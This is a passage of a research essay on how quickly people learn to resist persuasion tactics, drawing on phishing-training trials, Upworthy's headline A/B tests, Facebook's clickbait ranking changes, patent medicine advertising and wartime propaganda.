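The closest evidence on *p* comes from the American credit-card holders whose monthly fees fell by about 75% over four years. If the whole fall came from learning at a steady rate, *p* would be about 0.7% a week, a third of the value in the example. Half of people would then recognise a tactic after about 10 weeks with word of mouth and about two years without it. But automatic payments may explain much of the fall. Late fees are also easy to notice, so *p* could be far lower for exploits that people don't notice.

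Nobody seems to have measured *q* for a manipulative tactic. Interviews show that people hear about scams from friends, but not how many others each person tells. This gap is serious because the model's results depend much more on whether people talk than on how quickly they learn alone. Researchers could roughly estimate *q* by choosing a new scam and asking a different group of people each week whether they recognise it.

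It is also uncertain how much experience with one persuasive tactic helps people with another. The handball novices learned little about throws from the other side, but lessons about persuasion may carry over more. The model also assumes that everyone who recognises a tactic resists it, which is doubtful for tactics such as piling up facts.

The model leaves out forgetting, which is better measured, at least for late fees. If people forgot tactics as fast as the card holders' caution faded, by 10 to 20% a month, word of mouth would still keep awareness at roughly 88 to 94%, because those who remembered would keep reminding the others. Without word of mouth, awareness would level off at about 28 to 45%, so a tactic that nobody discussed would keep more than half its force however long the persuader used it.

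## What do people learn about persuasion over a lifetime?

Adults bring decades of experience with persuasion to each new message, while a six-year-old brings almost none. The awareness model leaves out this difference, because it assumes that nobody recognises a tactic at first and that everyone learns at the same rate. Psychologists and marketing researchers have studied how people acquire this experience and whether it helps them against tactics they have not met before.

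### When a friendly question becomes a sales tactic

Friestad and Wright describe persuasion as an encounter between two sides who each have goals and beliefs about the other. A customer listening to a car salesman draws on knowledge of cars, of this salesman and his dealership, and of persuasion itself. A customer who knows too little about cars to judge the price can still be wary when the salesman says the offer ends today.

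People's knowledge about persuasion includes persuaders' goals and tactics. *Persuasion and attitude change*, a set of teaching notes, also lists beliefs about how well tactics work and whether they are appropriate. So people can recognise a tactic and have no objection to it. Friestad and Wright thought people mainly wanted to stay in control of the outcome, and did not assume that they always use their knowledge to resist. Staying in control may mean accepting a good offer from someone who is obviously selling.

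In their model, an action changes its meaning once someone recognises it as a tactic. Suppose the salesman asks about the customer's children, and the customer enjoys the chat until realising that the salesman is working out which car to push. The customer may then trust him less than if he had never asked. Nielsen, Bellger and Siems apply the same idea to "washing", as when companies exaggerate how green they are. They argue that once customers suspect washing, the company's messages start to harm it. The awareness model leaves out this harm because it assumes that a recognised tactic merely stops working. If recognised tactics can backfire, persuaders have a stronger reason to choose ones that people won't notice.

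Recognising a tactic also takes attention. Campbell and Kirmani (2000) studied reactions to a shop assistant who flattered a customer. People busy with the shopping suspected the assistant less than people who were watching, unless the assistant's motive was obvious. The same person might therefore recognise a tactic in an advertisement but miss it in a fast conversation.

Friestad and Wright thought people learn about persuasion from experience, conversation, watching persuaders at work, and commentary in the news. People also learn by persuading others, as when children find out which arguments get them a later bedtime. As this knowledge spreads through a culture, a tactic that worked on one generation may fail on the next. The 1994 article presented a theory and did not estimate how long the learning or its spread takes.

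### From first advertisements to old age

Young children can tell advertisements from programmes before they understand what advertisements are for. Robertson and Rossiter (1974) studied American boys and found that about half of first-graders, who are six or seven, recognised that commercials try to persuade people, compared with 87% of third-graders and 99% of fifth-graders. Children thus take several years to learn this basic fact about advertising, even though they see it constantly. Much of the delay probably comes from how their minds develop.

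Scepticism soon follows. Boush, Friestad and Rose (1994) surveyed 426 American students in sixth to eighth grade, aged about 11 to 14. The students were already highly sceptical of television advertising, and the more sceptical ones tended to have a more adult understanding of advertisers' tactics.

Livingstone and Helsper (2006), in *Does Advertising Literacy Mediate the Effects of Advertising on Children?*, compared research on what children understand about advertising with research on how it affects them, especially their choice of food. If understanding protected children, advertising should have influenced teenagers less than young children, but the studies did not show this. Livingstone and Helsper suggest that young children respond to bright colours, jingles and cartoon characters, while teenagers respond more to arguments and wit. Children may therefore become vulnerable to new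 kinds of persuasion as they outgrow others.

*Reconsidering advertising literacy as a defense against advertising effects* offers another explanation. Much modern advertising appeals to feelings, and children usually watch it without thinking hard, so they may never apply what they know. A ten-year-old could explain why a cereal box has a cartoon tiger on it and still want the cereal. Neither explanation shows that the knowledge is useless, since a child prompted to think about the tiger might resist it. But asking people whether they recognise a tactic is the wrong way to measure adaptation.

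The evidence on older adults is mixed. According to the US Federal Trade Commission's figures for 2023, 44% of people in their twenties who reported a fraud had lost money, compared with 25% of those in their seventies, but older victims typically lost more. These figures may understate how susceptible older people are, since they might be more willing than younger people to report scams that failed. The figures also don't show how many people of each age encountered a scam.

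Experiments avoid this problem. Lin, Capecci and colleagues (2019), in *Susceptibility to Spear-Phishing Emails*, secretly sent fake scam emails to 100 young and 58 older internet users over three weeks. About 43% fell for at least one, and older women were the most susceptible. Young users became less likely to fall for the emails during the study, while older users did not improve. Older users were less aware of their own susceptibility. The groups were small and differed in more than age, including how long they had used the internet. Still, the result suggests that a lifetime of dealing with salesmen and advertisements may not help much with a newer medium, and that older people may adapt more slowly.

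### Seeing that one can be fooled

Adults who know more about persuasion tend to react to it differently. *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021), by Martin Eisend and Farid Tarrahi, combined the results of many studies. Most found that such knowledge makes people more likely to use coping responses and lowers their opinion of what marketers do, but the findings varied considerably. Someone who thinks less of an advertisement may also still buy the product.

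It is less clear how much people learn from each additional exposure. A second meta-analysis, *How Marketer Actions Influence Persuasion Knowledge* (Eisend and Tarrahi, 2022), found a nonlinear relationship between marketers' actions and what consumers know about persuasion, so doubling the use of a tactic may not double what people learn from it.

A label can point out a tactic that people would otherwise have to recognise themselves. Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content*, combined 61 papers on labels that tell people a company has paid for what they are reading or watching. The labels lowered people's opinion of the brand. This is evidence that a warning can work when it arrives with the message, but someone must already know about the tactic to write the label.

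People can also know about a tactic and assume that it works only on others. Sagarin, Cialdini and colleagues (2002) studied this in *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability* by teaching students to distinguish advertisements with a real expert on the product from those with someone dressed up as one. In their third experiment, some students first saw an advertisement with a fake expert and wrote down how convincing it was. The researchers then pointed out that anyone who had found it even somewhat convincing had been fooled. Other students were simply told that people like them were vulnerable. Only the students who had seen their own mistake became clearly more resistant to fake experts.

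This is some of the best evidence that feedback matters. Both groups had learned the same rule, but only one had also learned that they needed it. People who never discover their mistakes don't learn this, and each time they are fooled without noticing, they may become even more confident that they are hard to fool.

In the second experiment, the resistance extended to new examples of the tactic and was still present days later, outside the laboratory. So a single lesson can protect people against a class of messages if it gives them a rule that fits the whole class. But all the new examples used fake experts, so the experiments did not test whether the lesson also helped against other tactics, such as a false deadline.

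### Ten fake emails at a hospital

A much larger trial tested whether lessons carry over between less similar tactics. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, studied 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, an American health system. Phishing emails are made to look as if they come from someone the reader trusts, usually to steal a password or install harmful software. In 2023, the organisation sent employees harmless imitations in eight monthly rounds and counted anyone who clicked the link as having failed.

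The organisation had randomly assigned employees to five groups. In the control group, a click led to an error page. In the other four, it led to a page that told employees they had fallen for a test and explained how to spot phishing. Two groups got written tips and two answered questions. Within each pair, one group's page used a general example and the other's used the email the employee had just clicked. There were ten emails, which groups of employees received in different orders.

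Training helped a little, lowering the average click rate across the ten emails by 1.7 percentage points, from nearly 14% in the control group to about 12% in the trained groups. Which email people received mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while almost 31% clicked on one about vacation policy.

Most employees got a different email each month, so the trial gives a rough estimate of how much each round carries over to later emails. If each round made all later emails less effective by the same share, and nobody forgot anything, the difference between the groups would imply a reduction of about 3% per round. At that rate, a new email would be just over half as effective after twenty rounds.

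Even a very small search could cancel this gain. A scammer who tried all ten emails and kept the best would get about 2.4 times as many clicks as with an average one. With a carry-over of 3%, it would take about 29 monthly rounds to reduce the best email's click rate to that of an average one. Even this may be too optimistic, because about 31% of people clicked on the vacation email with or without training. The largest relative improvement was for an email about a login problem, where clicks fell from 3.4% to about 1.1%. But training had no such benefit for a similar email about Outlook passwords, so it is hard to say which tactics the lessons covered.

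The low figure partly reflects how few people got a lesson in each round. Only employees who clicked saw the training page, about 10% in a typical month. The number who had seen it grew steadily, so on average perhaps a quarter to a third of employees in the trained groups had had a lesson before any given email arrived. If they accounted for the whole improvement, their click rate fell by about five to seven percentage points. That would be a worthwhile effect from one or two short lessons, though these employees were probably more likely than average to click to begin with.

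More than half of the training sessions ended within 10 seconds, and employees completed only 24%. Those who completed a question-and-answer lesson had 19% lower odds of failing later than those who received one but didn't finish it. Ho and colleagues think the lesson itself may have helped, because employees who finished the written tips did no better than those who didn't. But the questions took more effort to finish, so those who finished them may already have been more careful.

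Employees also had little reason to take the lesson seriously, because the organisation had assured them that failing would not affect their jobs. A mistake therefore had milder consequences for them than a late fee has for a card holder. The hospital's control group clicked on emails for eight months without learning that they were fake, so the 1.7 points measure what feedback and advice added to exposure, not how much people learned from exposure alone.

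The weakness was spread widely across the staff, not limited to a few gullible employees. By the end, 56% had clicked at least once, compared with the roughly 65% expected if everyone had been equally likely to click on each email. Hundreds of people avoided the first seven emails and then clicked on the eighth. After seven months they might reasonably have thought themselves immune, but they had probably not yet received an email that would fool them.

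### How long a lesson lasts

The employees also had to take a general course on computer security every year. Ho and colleagues found no sign that those who had just taken it did better than those who had taken it long ago. A benefit that lasted for years could also produce this result, but earlier studies they describe make that unlikely. In some, people's scores on security quizzes rose right after training but returned to their old level within four or five months. In another, the benefit disappeared after one month.

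Reminders may matter more than the content of a lesson. Ho and colleagues describe a smaller experiment at another organisation, in which employees who received training did no better than those who received only an email warning of consequences if they failed again. A reminder that scams exist could help against many kinds of scam at once, which would be an advantage if automated search finds new ones quickly. But people would need frequent reminders and may tire of them.

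These results suggest that *c* differs between lessons. General alertness covers more tactics than a rule about fake experts, but it is weaker and probably fades sooner. Habits such as typing in a bank's address instead of following a link, or calling back before sending money, work even against a tactic nobody has recognised, but only for people who follow them every time.

### Suspicion of honest messages

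An employee who ignored every email would have passed all eight tests. The hospital trial didn't measure whether training also made people ignore genuine messages, and the harm from missing those messages could easily exceed the benefit. Suppose an employee gets 200 genuine emails that matter for every phishing email, and normally falls for 12% of phishing emails. If training makes them ignore a tenth of all their email, they will miss about 1,700 of these genuine emails for each scam they avoid.

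Some lessons do better than this. After the lesson in the first experiment by Sagarin and colleagues, students found ads with fake experts less persuasive and ads with real experts more persuasive. *Beyond Skepticism* (Isaac and Grayson, 2017) reports a similar effect in four studies, in which thinking about persuasion tactics could make people trust a seller more if the seller used a tactic they considered credible. For example, a shopper who knows how easily companies can invent customer reviews may put more weight on an independent test.

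Other lessons mostly make people more distrustful. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed experiments on online games that teach players to spot misinformation by letting them produce it. They found that players became more likely to call news false, whether or not it was, but no better at telling true news from false. But Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024) found that players did get better at telling the two apart when they also practised on examples and learned which of their answers were right.

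## What happened when A/B tests optimized headlines?

Readers of headlines get some of the feedback that helped these players. Anyone who opens a story soon finds out whether it was worth opening, so people should learn to resist misleading headlines faster than they learn to resist most other exploits. Publishers also learn quickly, because they can count clicks. The American website Upworthy was a pioneer in testing headlines this way, and researchers now have results from more than 30,000 of its A/B tests.

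### How Upworthy wrote its headlines

Upworthy started in March 2012 to find large audiences for "stuff that matters", which often meant stories about social problems. It took most of its material from elsewhere on the internet and competed through how it presented that material. *The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) describes how writers and editors drafted about five combinations of headline and picture for each story and tested them against one another on visitors to the website. An editor watched the results come in, ended the test when they seemed clear enough, and picked a version to publish, though not always the most clicked one. If no version did well, the staff could write new ones and test those.

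*When curiosity gaps backfire* (Aubin Le Quéré and Matias, 2025) gives an early example of what a new headline could do. One video had the caption "Zach Wahls Speaks About Family" until Upworthy gave it a new headline, "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This is What They Got". It attracted 17 million views. Publishers call headlines that withhold the key fact "curiosity gap" headlines. Another Upworthy headline described a librarian who refused to lend a child books because of his skin colour, and ended "That Backfired For Her."

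Within two years of its launch, Upworthy had over 80 million visitors a month, more than the *New York Times* or the *Washington Post*, according to *The (Null) Effects of Clickbait Headlines on Polarization, Trust and Learning* (Munger et al., 2019). People shared its articles on Facebook more often than those of all mainstream American media combined, and many other publishers copied its headlines.

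The headline style probably doesn't explain all of the growth. In *Helping You Find More News to Talk About*, Kacholia and Ji (2013) reported that Facebook's average traffic to media sites had almost tripled in a year, so any publisher whose stories did well on Facebook was likely to grow.

### What the archive contains

The Upworthy Research Archive holds 32,487 experiments from January 2013 to April 2015. In these experiments, the software assigned visitors to a version about 538 million times. About 8.2 million of those assignments, or 1.5%, led to a click. The software treated each browsing session as a new participant, so it could count the same person many times.

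Upworthy thus ran about 39 tests a day. Its engineers recalled running only one at a time. If so, the average test can't have taken much more than half an hour.

Most of these tests could detect only large differences between headlines. *How A/B testing changes the dynamics of information spreading* (Ottaviani, Nickl and colleagues, 2021) reports that a typical test had four versions and 201 clicks, or about 50 clicks per version. Chance would often change the difference between two versions by about ten clicks, so an editor could be fairly confident that one headline was better only if it got around 40% more clicks than the other. But staff who saw thousands of results could learn which styles usually won.

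The archive also has a serious fault, which Matias (2024) describes. A scholar noticed that some versions had far more viewers than others in the same test, which should rarely happen if software assigns people at random. The problem ran from June 25, 2013 to January 10, 2014 and may have affected 22% of the tests. The team's best guess is that a cache, which stores copies of web pages to cope with heavy traffic, saved a page with one headline and showed it to everybody until the copy expired. Visitors at nine o'clock might then have seen one headline and visitors at ten another, so a difference in clicks could have reflected the time of day. The imbalance varied with the hour when a test began, which is consistent with this explanation.

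Seven research teams had already used the archive to study what makes people click. They repeated their analyses without the suspect tests, and none of their findings changed materially. Negative words, for example, still attracted clicks. But the fault is a bigger problem for research on why the style declined, because the suspect months include much of Upworthy's rise and the weeks when Facebook first changed how it ranked articles.

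### How much should a headline withhold?

Earlier experiments conflicted on whether curiosity-gap headlines work. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias list nine results, of which two favoured such headlines, three went against them, and four showed no clear effect.

To explain this, they scored Upworthy's headlines by how concrete the words were. On their scale of 0 to 5, "tomato" scores 5 and "idea" scores 1.62. Across 8,977 tests, more concrete wording brought more clicks when the versions were vague overall, and fewer when they were already concrete. So the best headlines gave readers a moderate amount of information, and an editor who kept removing facts would eventually have lost clicks.

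This limits how strong the tactic can become, however many tests a publisher runs. Each visitor saw only one version, so the result concerns how informative that headline was and doesn't show that people had grown tired of vague headlines.

### When did Facebook change its ranking?

Upworthy's audience shrank almost as fast as it had grown. By November 2014 the site had 20 million visitors a month, a quarter of its earlier figure. Munger and colleagues attribute the decline to Facebook, which began ranking stories lower if people clicked on them and came straight back, because it took this as a sign of regret. They date the change to November 2013, but the paper that introduced the archive dates Facebook's move against Upworthy's style to 2016.

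Facebook's announcements show that these were separate changes, and that the first date is probably wrong. In December 2013, Kacholia and Ji announced a ranking that favoured "high quality" articles over memes, but they didn't mention clickbait or how soon people returned to Facebook. Facebook also said it would pay closer attention to how often people clicked on articles on their phones, which might have helped Upworthy. Journalists still saw the change as an attack on sites like Upworthy. Nieman Lab's *This Week in Review* (2013) called it a "viral content crackdown".

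Facebook first announced the measure of regret in August 2014. El-Arini and Tang explained that the ranking would also compare clicks with likes, comments and shares, since a story that many people open but few discuss has probably disappointed its readers.

Fortune (2016) lists two later updates, in 2015 and early 2016, that took account of how long people spent reading. In August 2016, Facebook introduced the software that recognised typical clickbait phrases. Peysakhovich and Hendrix explained that Facebook would rank every link from a website lower if the site consistently used such phrases, until it stopped. In May 2017, *New Updates to Reduce Clickbait Headlines* (Babu, Liu and Zhang, 2017) announced that Facebook would also judge each post separately. By then, Facebook had sorted hundreds of thousands of headlines and used different signals for those that withheld information and those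 that exaggerated.

Facebook may have tested the measure of regret before announcing it. If it did not, the measure had less than three months to affect Upworthy's traffic by November 2014. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias put Upworthy's audience in 2014 at about 50 million people a month. If that figure describes the first half of the year, about half of the fall from 80 million to 20 million happened before the announcement. These visitor counts may not be comparable, but they suggest that other causes could explain much of the fall.

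### Did readers get tired of it?

Some people found the style annoying. Somebody made a browser extension, Downworthy, that replaced words such as "Awesome" in headlines, and other media organisations complained about Upworthy's success. In March 2015 Upworthy's co-founder Peter Koechley apologised, saying "sorry we kind of broke the internet last year", and promised to change.

A/B testing may itself speed up this kind of fatigue. In preliminary results from a simulation by Ottaviani and colleagues, testing made the headlines that spread through a social network more alike, because features that won early displaced the rest. If tactics become less effective as they become common, a search that leads every publisher to the same tactic will weaken it sooner.

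The clearest evidence that readers punish clickbait comes from China. In *Seeing Is Not Always Believing*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2020) studied accounts on the social media platform WeChat that belonged to one company and had at least 50,000 subscribers each. As an account posted more clickbait, its traffic first rose and then fell. The pattern was stronger for older accounts, which had more subscribers to lose. Zhang and colleagues think disappointed readers came to distrust the accounts and left. But accounts that were already losing readers might have turned to clickbait in response, which could produce a similar pattern.

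Leaving was also easier on WeChat, where people subscribe to an account and can cancel. On Facebook, someone who was sick of Upworthy would still see its stories whenever friends shared them.

Readers on social media could hurt a publisher by not sharing its articles. In *Did clickbait crack the code on virality?*, Mukherjee, Dutta and De Bruyn (2022) examined 19,386 articles from 27 leading online publishers and found that people shared clickbait articles on Twitter far less than others. They argue that some readers see clickbait as an attempt to manipulate them, think less of the publisher, and don't share the story. This is an example of persuasion knowledge, although share counts alone can't show what readers were thinking. Upworthy doesn't fit the pattern well, since people shared its stories in huge numbers in 2013. Perhaps readers became more suspicious later, or Upworthy's stories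 were better than most clickbait.

A small fall in sharing can greatly reduce a publisher's audience. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people find a story by themselves, and each reader brings in 0.9 more readers on average by sharing it. The story will reach 1,000 / (1 − 0.9), or 10,000 people. If each reader brings in only 0.8 more, it will reach 5,000. If readers share a third less, so that each brings in 0.6 more, it will reach 2,500, a fall of three-quarters like Upworthy's. The same would happen if Facebook showed each shared story to a third fewer friends. Either readers or Facebook could therefore have caused the collapse without changing very much, and its size is little evidence of which did.

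### Did the same headlines stop working?

Upworthy tested similar headlines repeatedly for over two years, so its archive might show whether readers tired of them. In *TEA-Time*, Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the archive to test whether an effect measured in one month predicts the effect in another. They left out the suspect months and sorted the headlines by meaning into 50 groups.

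Suppose headlines of type A beat type B in January, and an editor wants to know by how much they would win in July. One of the methods uses another pair, C and D, that Upworthy tested in both months:

(A's lead over B in July) ≈ (A's lead over B in January) × (C's lead over D in July) / (C's lead over D in January)

If C's lead has halved since January, the method assumes that A's lead has halved too. This would be reasonable if readers were just tiring of everything at the same rate.

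Parikh and colleagues tried to predict how two such leads would change over the rest of 2014. For one pair, the predictions rose and fell with the real lead (a correlation of 0.97). For the other, they tended to move in the opposite direction (−0.87), although the original lead was so small that it could have been chance. The advantage of one kind of headline over another therefore varied during the year, and a single rate of fatigue doesn't explain the changes in both pairs.

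They were testing a method and did not look for a steady decline, but they report that the click rate of a typical group of headlines changed by about 15% from one month to the next. That figure includes both rises and falls, so it does not show whether click rates fell over time. Eleven falls of 15% in a row would leave only 17% of the original rate, while rises and falls that cancelled out would leave it almost unchanged. The groups are also a poor way to study the curiosity gap, because headlines with similar meanings can withhold very different amounts of information.

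Even a perfect analysis of these tests could miss most of the fatigue, because Upworthy tested its headlines on people who were already on its website, and anyone who had tired of them had probably stopped visiting. This may be why the language model that Jung and An trained on the earlier tests still predicted the results of later ones well. The remaining readers could have kept the same taste in headlines while most of the audience left.

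### Why readers alone probably didn't end it

The curiosity gap still seemed to work for other publishers after 2014, which suggests that readers had not learned to ignore it by then. In August 2016, Facebook was still seeing Pages that relied on it. Munger and colleagues cite reports from BuzzSumo, a company that tracks what people share online, which found that the most successful curiosity-gap headlines still got millions of Facebook shares before the change of May 2017. Afterwards, only two got more than 200,000.

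This is the best evidence that Facebook caused most of the decline in these headlines. Four years after Upworthy's rise, enough people were still clicking on and sharing them to make them worth writing, and the most popular ones disappeared only when the platform stopped promoting them. BuzzSumo also found a general decline in sharing, which explains some of the drop, but a fall from millions to 200,000 seems too large for that to explain all of it.

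Facebook still depended on its readers for evidence, but those who returned from a story after a few seconds didn't have to recognise a tactic, remember it or warn anyone. Facebook combined millions of these quick returns to protect people who hadn't yet seen the story. Kokotajlo's argument that software can learn from everyone at once therefore applied to defenders as well as persuaders.

The measure of regret had its own flaws. Digiday pointed out that it might penalize publishers who deliver the news efficiently, since a reader who only wants a football result can be satisfied in five seconds. It would not penalize a vague headline that led to a video people enjoyed, which seems right because a headline is hardly an exploit if readers are glad they clicked.

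The phrase detector, by contrast, looked for a style whether or not readers regretted clicking, so publishers could escape it by finding another style. Munger and colleagues think many did, and that headlines appealing to political loyalties took over. Their example, from the *New York Post*, is "Democrats are freaking out over a possible President Trump." It withholds nothing, so software that looks for missing information should not flag it. BuzzSumo found that partisan sharing grew while other clickbait declined.

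Munger and colleagues tested the new style in two online experiments. Participants read the same news story about jobs under either a plain headline, such as "Trump economic policies working", or one that added that Democrats wouldn't like the news. The partisan version had no detectable effect on their trust in the media, their feelings about the two parties, or how much of the story they remembered. A single headline of this kind may therefore do little harm, but it may also give readers little reason to become suspicious. The experiments couldn't measure the effect of seeing hundreds of them.

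### Forty million headlines

While Upworthy's formula was disappearing from Facebook, ordinary news headlines were becoming more like Upworthy's. In *The evolution of online news headlines*, Nickl, Moussaïd and Lorenz-Spreen (2025) analysed about 40 million English-language headlines from the past two decades. Roughly nine million came from the *New York Times*, the *Guardian*, the *Times of India* and ABC News Australia. The rest, dating from 2010 onwards, came from news websites in 20 countries. They compared these with Upworthy's headlines at one extreme and scientific paper titles at the other.

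Headlines grew by about a quarter of a word each year. They became more negative and more likely to contain verbs, pronouns, and words such as "why" and "what". In 2000, about half of the headlines in the *New York Times* were noun phrases like "Second Thoughts on Lighter Sentences for Drug Smugglers", a form that later became much less common. Its headlines on sport, world news and other subjects all changed in similar ways.

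Nickl and colleagues found that headlines changed in similar ways at sites with high ratings for journalistic quality and sites with lower ones, although they left out the least reliable sites. Right-leaning outlets shifted more than others towards negative headlines and headlines written as full sentences.

The study can't show that A/B testing made publishers write like Upworthy, although the *New York Times* does test its headlines. It tracks what publishers wrote, not why they wrote it or how readers responded. Printed newspapers had little space, so their editors kept headlines terse, and online editors no longer needed to. Nickl and colleagues mention an earlier study in which journalists who rewrote headlines for the web made them longer, even though this didn't bring more clicks. Some of the change may be a new fashion in writing.

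These features also aren't exploits in themselves. "Why Your Rent Is Going Up" has a pronoun, a verb and a "why", but still tells readers what the article is about. A longer headline may tell them more than a short one. The most likely explanation is that publishers kept the parts of the style that attracted readers without disappointing them, and that Facebook's ranking encouraged this by demoting articles that disappointed readers. If so, the ranking changes improved headlines without making them less optimized for clicks.

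Headlines that withhold the key fact haven't disappeared either. Public Health Post's *This Headline Will Make You Angry… And That's the Point* reports that Jieun Shin and colleagues examined 568 Facebook headlines from 95 American news outlets, including the *New York Times*. Many were about topics such as COVID-19 vaccines, so they appeared years after Facebook's changes. One of the three types of clickbait in the sample was "information bait", another name for the curiosity gap.

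### How long each change took

Upworthy lost three-quarters of its audience in about a year, but its best-known tactic took much longer to fade. The site was already growing quickly in 2013, and headlines of this kind kept getting millions of shares until 2017. The time people and institutions took to deal with the tactic (*L*) was therefore about four years, even though readers could judge each story almost immediately. Facebook's first announced measure against clickbait came 33 months before the one that seems to have worked. The milder features of these headlines spread over two decades, and there is no sign that readers have learned to resist them, or that most would want to.

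Upworthy could test a headline in about half an hour, but the search for new styles was much slower. Its 32,487 tests mostly refined a style it had already used successfully before the archive begins. The next widely successful style, the partisan headline, seems to have taken over around 2016 or 2017. If that counts as the next tactic, the time between discoveries (*F*) was also three or four years, and *L*/*F* was close to one.

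However, people wrote all of Upworthy's headlines and tended to imitate what had worked. If software had produced a different successful style every month, publishers would have had 33 new styles by the time Facebook curbed the first.

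## How did audiences adapt to earlier persuasion media?

Upworthy's headlines took about four years to fade, but Upworthy was only one publisher on one new medium. Older media have longer histories, some of which run from a tactic's first use to a law or industry rule against it. Two of the most famous legends about these media greatly exaggerate how helpless early audiences were.

### A train and a Martian invasion

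In 1896, the Lumière brothers showed Parisians a fifty-second film of a train pulling into a station. Loiperdinger (2004), in *Lumière's Arrival of the Train*, found no trace in Paris police files or press reports from the time that the audience fled for fear of being run over, as legend has it. The Lumières showed their films in a crowded basement with steep stairs, so a stampede would almost certainly have injured someone. The picture was also silent, black and white, and less than three metres wide, and it flickered badly.

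Loiperdinger thinks the story that early audiences fled from a filmed train came from a figure of speech. One early reviewer wrote that the locomotive grew until it looked as if it would crush the audience, and later writers left out the "as if". The same reviewer complained about the jittery picture, so he can hardly have mistaken it for a real train. A Berlin projectionist did recall people fleeing their seats, but only twenty years later, when the story was already an old joke. A British comedy of 1901 had shown a countryman running away from a filmed train.

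The second legend is that Orson Welles's radio play *The War of the Worlds* caused mass panic when CBS broadcast it on October 30, 1938. Parts of the play imitated news flashes about a Martian landing, and the next day's newspapers said listeners had panicked. But a ratings service had telephoned 5,000 households that evening, the media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow wrote in Slate (2013). Only 2% were listening to Welles, and nobody said they were listening to the news.

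In 1940, the psychologist Hadley Cantril gave academic credibility to the story that the 1938 War of the Worlds radio broadcast had caused a panic, estimating that it frightened about a million people. He relied on a survey taken six weeks after the broadcast, when people had already read about the panic, and its estimate of the audience was more than twice as high as any other. He also treated listeners who were only frightened or excited as if they had panicked, although people often listen to radio dramas to be frightened.

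Pooley and Socolow attribute the exaggerated accounts of panic to newspapers, which had lost advertising to radio and wanted to discredit it. The Daily Beast reports that another historian of the broadcast agrees that the panic was exaggerated but doubts this motive, because newspaper circulation was rising along with radio's popularity. A newspaper can gain readers while losing advertisers, so both could be right. CBS later celebrated the broadcast, perhaps because a story about radio's power over listeners helped it sell advertising. A medium's owners and its rivals can therefore both gain from exaggerating its influence.

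The legends are poor evidence for either side of the debate about adaptation. They can make people seem either easy to fool or quick to learn. Audiences who supposedly fled in 1896 were laughing at the idea by 1901, which looks like fast learning, but they had little to learn if hardly anyone had fled.

### Medicines that did not have to work

Patent medicine makers fooled far more people for far longer, advertising directly to the public and often claiming to cure serious diseases. Troesken (2010), in *The Elasticity of Demand With Respect to Product Failures*, estimates that Americans' real spending per person on these medicines grew 114-fold between 1810 and 1939, while income per person grew fivefold.

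People kept buying patent medicines, which is surprising because someone who took a tonic for tuberculosis and stayed ill had good reason to think it didn't work. In most markets, people give up after enough failures of this kind. But Troesken argues that patent medicine buyers kept looking for a cure because they were still ill, so when one brand failed, they tried another. They may have learned to distrust one brand, with almost none of that distrust carrying over to the next.

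Real medical advances, such as the discovery that germs cause disease, also helped the quacks, perhaps because their products resembled medicines that worked.

*A Normal Market* disputes that this was deception. It argues that doctors held much the same false beliefs as their patients, and that the makers sincerely believed in their medicines. If so, the buyers' slowness is weak evidence of how people resist tricks, because nobody knew enough to warn them. The argument is more convincing for 1810 than for the 1930s, when doctors knew much more.

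By 1905, Americans were spending about $75 million a year on patent medicines, and journalists were attacking the trade as a fraud. Congress passed the Pure Food and Drugs Act in 1906, but according to the FDA, the Supreme Court ruled in 1911 that the law didn't cover false claims about what a medicine could cure. Congress amended it the following year, but the government still had to prove that a claim was fraudulent as well as false. Congress didn't require manufacturers to show that their drugs worked until 1962.

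Sellers found new tactics faster than audiences adapted. The National Library of Medicine's *Pure Food and Drugs* describes advertisements from around 1910 that looked like harmless recipes to take to the nearest drugstore but included the seller's own product as an ingredient. The disguise suggests that some readers had become wary of anything sold as a patent medicine, although sellers may also have wanted to get past newspapers that refused patent medicine advertisements.

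### Lies about one war and doubts about the next

In the First World War, governments spread many of the falsehoods. Atrocity propaganda began in August 1914, and all sides used it. *Othering/Atrocity Propaganda* (Bruendel, 2014) explains that the Allies were especially successful because they mixed reports of real German violations of the laws of war with exaggeration and rumour. Official inquiries, such as Britain's Bryce Committee, lent authority to the newspaper reports, according to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-Online. Readers who judged reports by their source's reputation would therefore have had good reason to believe them.

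*The German Corpse Factory* (Badsey, 2020) describes a notorious false story from April 1917, when British newspapers claimed that the German army was processing its own dead soldiers to obtain glycerine for shells.

Soldiers were among the first to stop believing atrocity reports. Robert Graves, who fought on the Western Front, is quoted in Spartacus Educational's *Atrocities in the First World War* as recalling that he and his comrades thought the accounts of rape and mutilation in Belgium ridiculous. Soldiers could compare the reports with what they saw, but they could also be wrong, since they had not seen everything that happened in Belgium. Civilians at home could not make that comparison, and many learned the details only after the war, from books such as Ponsonby's *Falsehood in War-Time* (1929), which devoted a chapter to the corpse factory story twelve years after it appeared.

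The American journalist Clyde Miller had a more personal reason to distrust propaganda. In 1918, he reported an antiwar speech by the socialist leader Eugene Debs, pressed for a prosecution and testified at the trial. Debs received a ten-year sentence. Miller then spent time in France and decided that propaganda had fooled him, just as the students discovered that a fake expert had convinced them. He went on to campaign for Debs's release.

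In 1937, Miller founded the Institute for Propaganda Analysis with money from Edward Filene, a department-store owner. The institute's *How to Detect Propaganda* (1937) taught readers to recognise seven common devices, on the theory that propaganda works mainly because people fail to notice it. For example, "card stacking" meant choosing and distorting facts to favour one side, and "bandwagon" meant urging people to do what everyone else was doing. These categories were broad enough to cover future messages, so the lessons might have carried over well to new propaganda.

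Schiffrin (2022), in *Fighting Disinformation in the 1930s*, reports that the Institute for Propaganda Analysis had 4,000 newsletter subscribers by 1938 and counted a million schoolchildren who used its methods. These figures measure how many people it reached, but not whether they became harder to fool. The institute ran short of money and closed in January 1942, just after the United States entered the war. Scholars mostly consider it a failure, citing its weak theory, accusations that it sympathised with communism, and the government's new need for propaganda of its own.

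The Institute for Propaganda Analysis defined propaganda so broadly that the term covered almost any deliberate attempt to persuade. Miller saw no danger in this because he believed analysis could not harm propaganda for a good cause. But people who learn to recognise falsehoods by their appearance may also reject the truth when it looks similar, and by 1942 people were already rejecting true reports from occupied Europe for this reason.

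### When the reports were true

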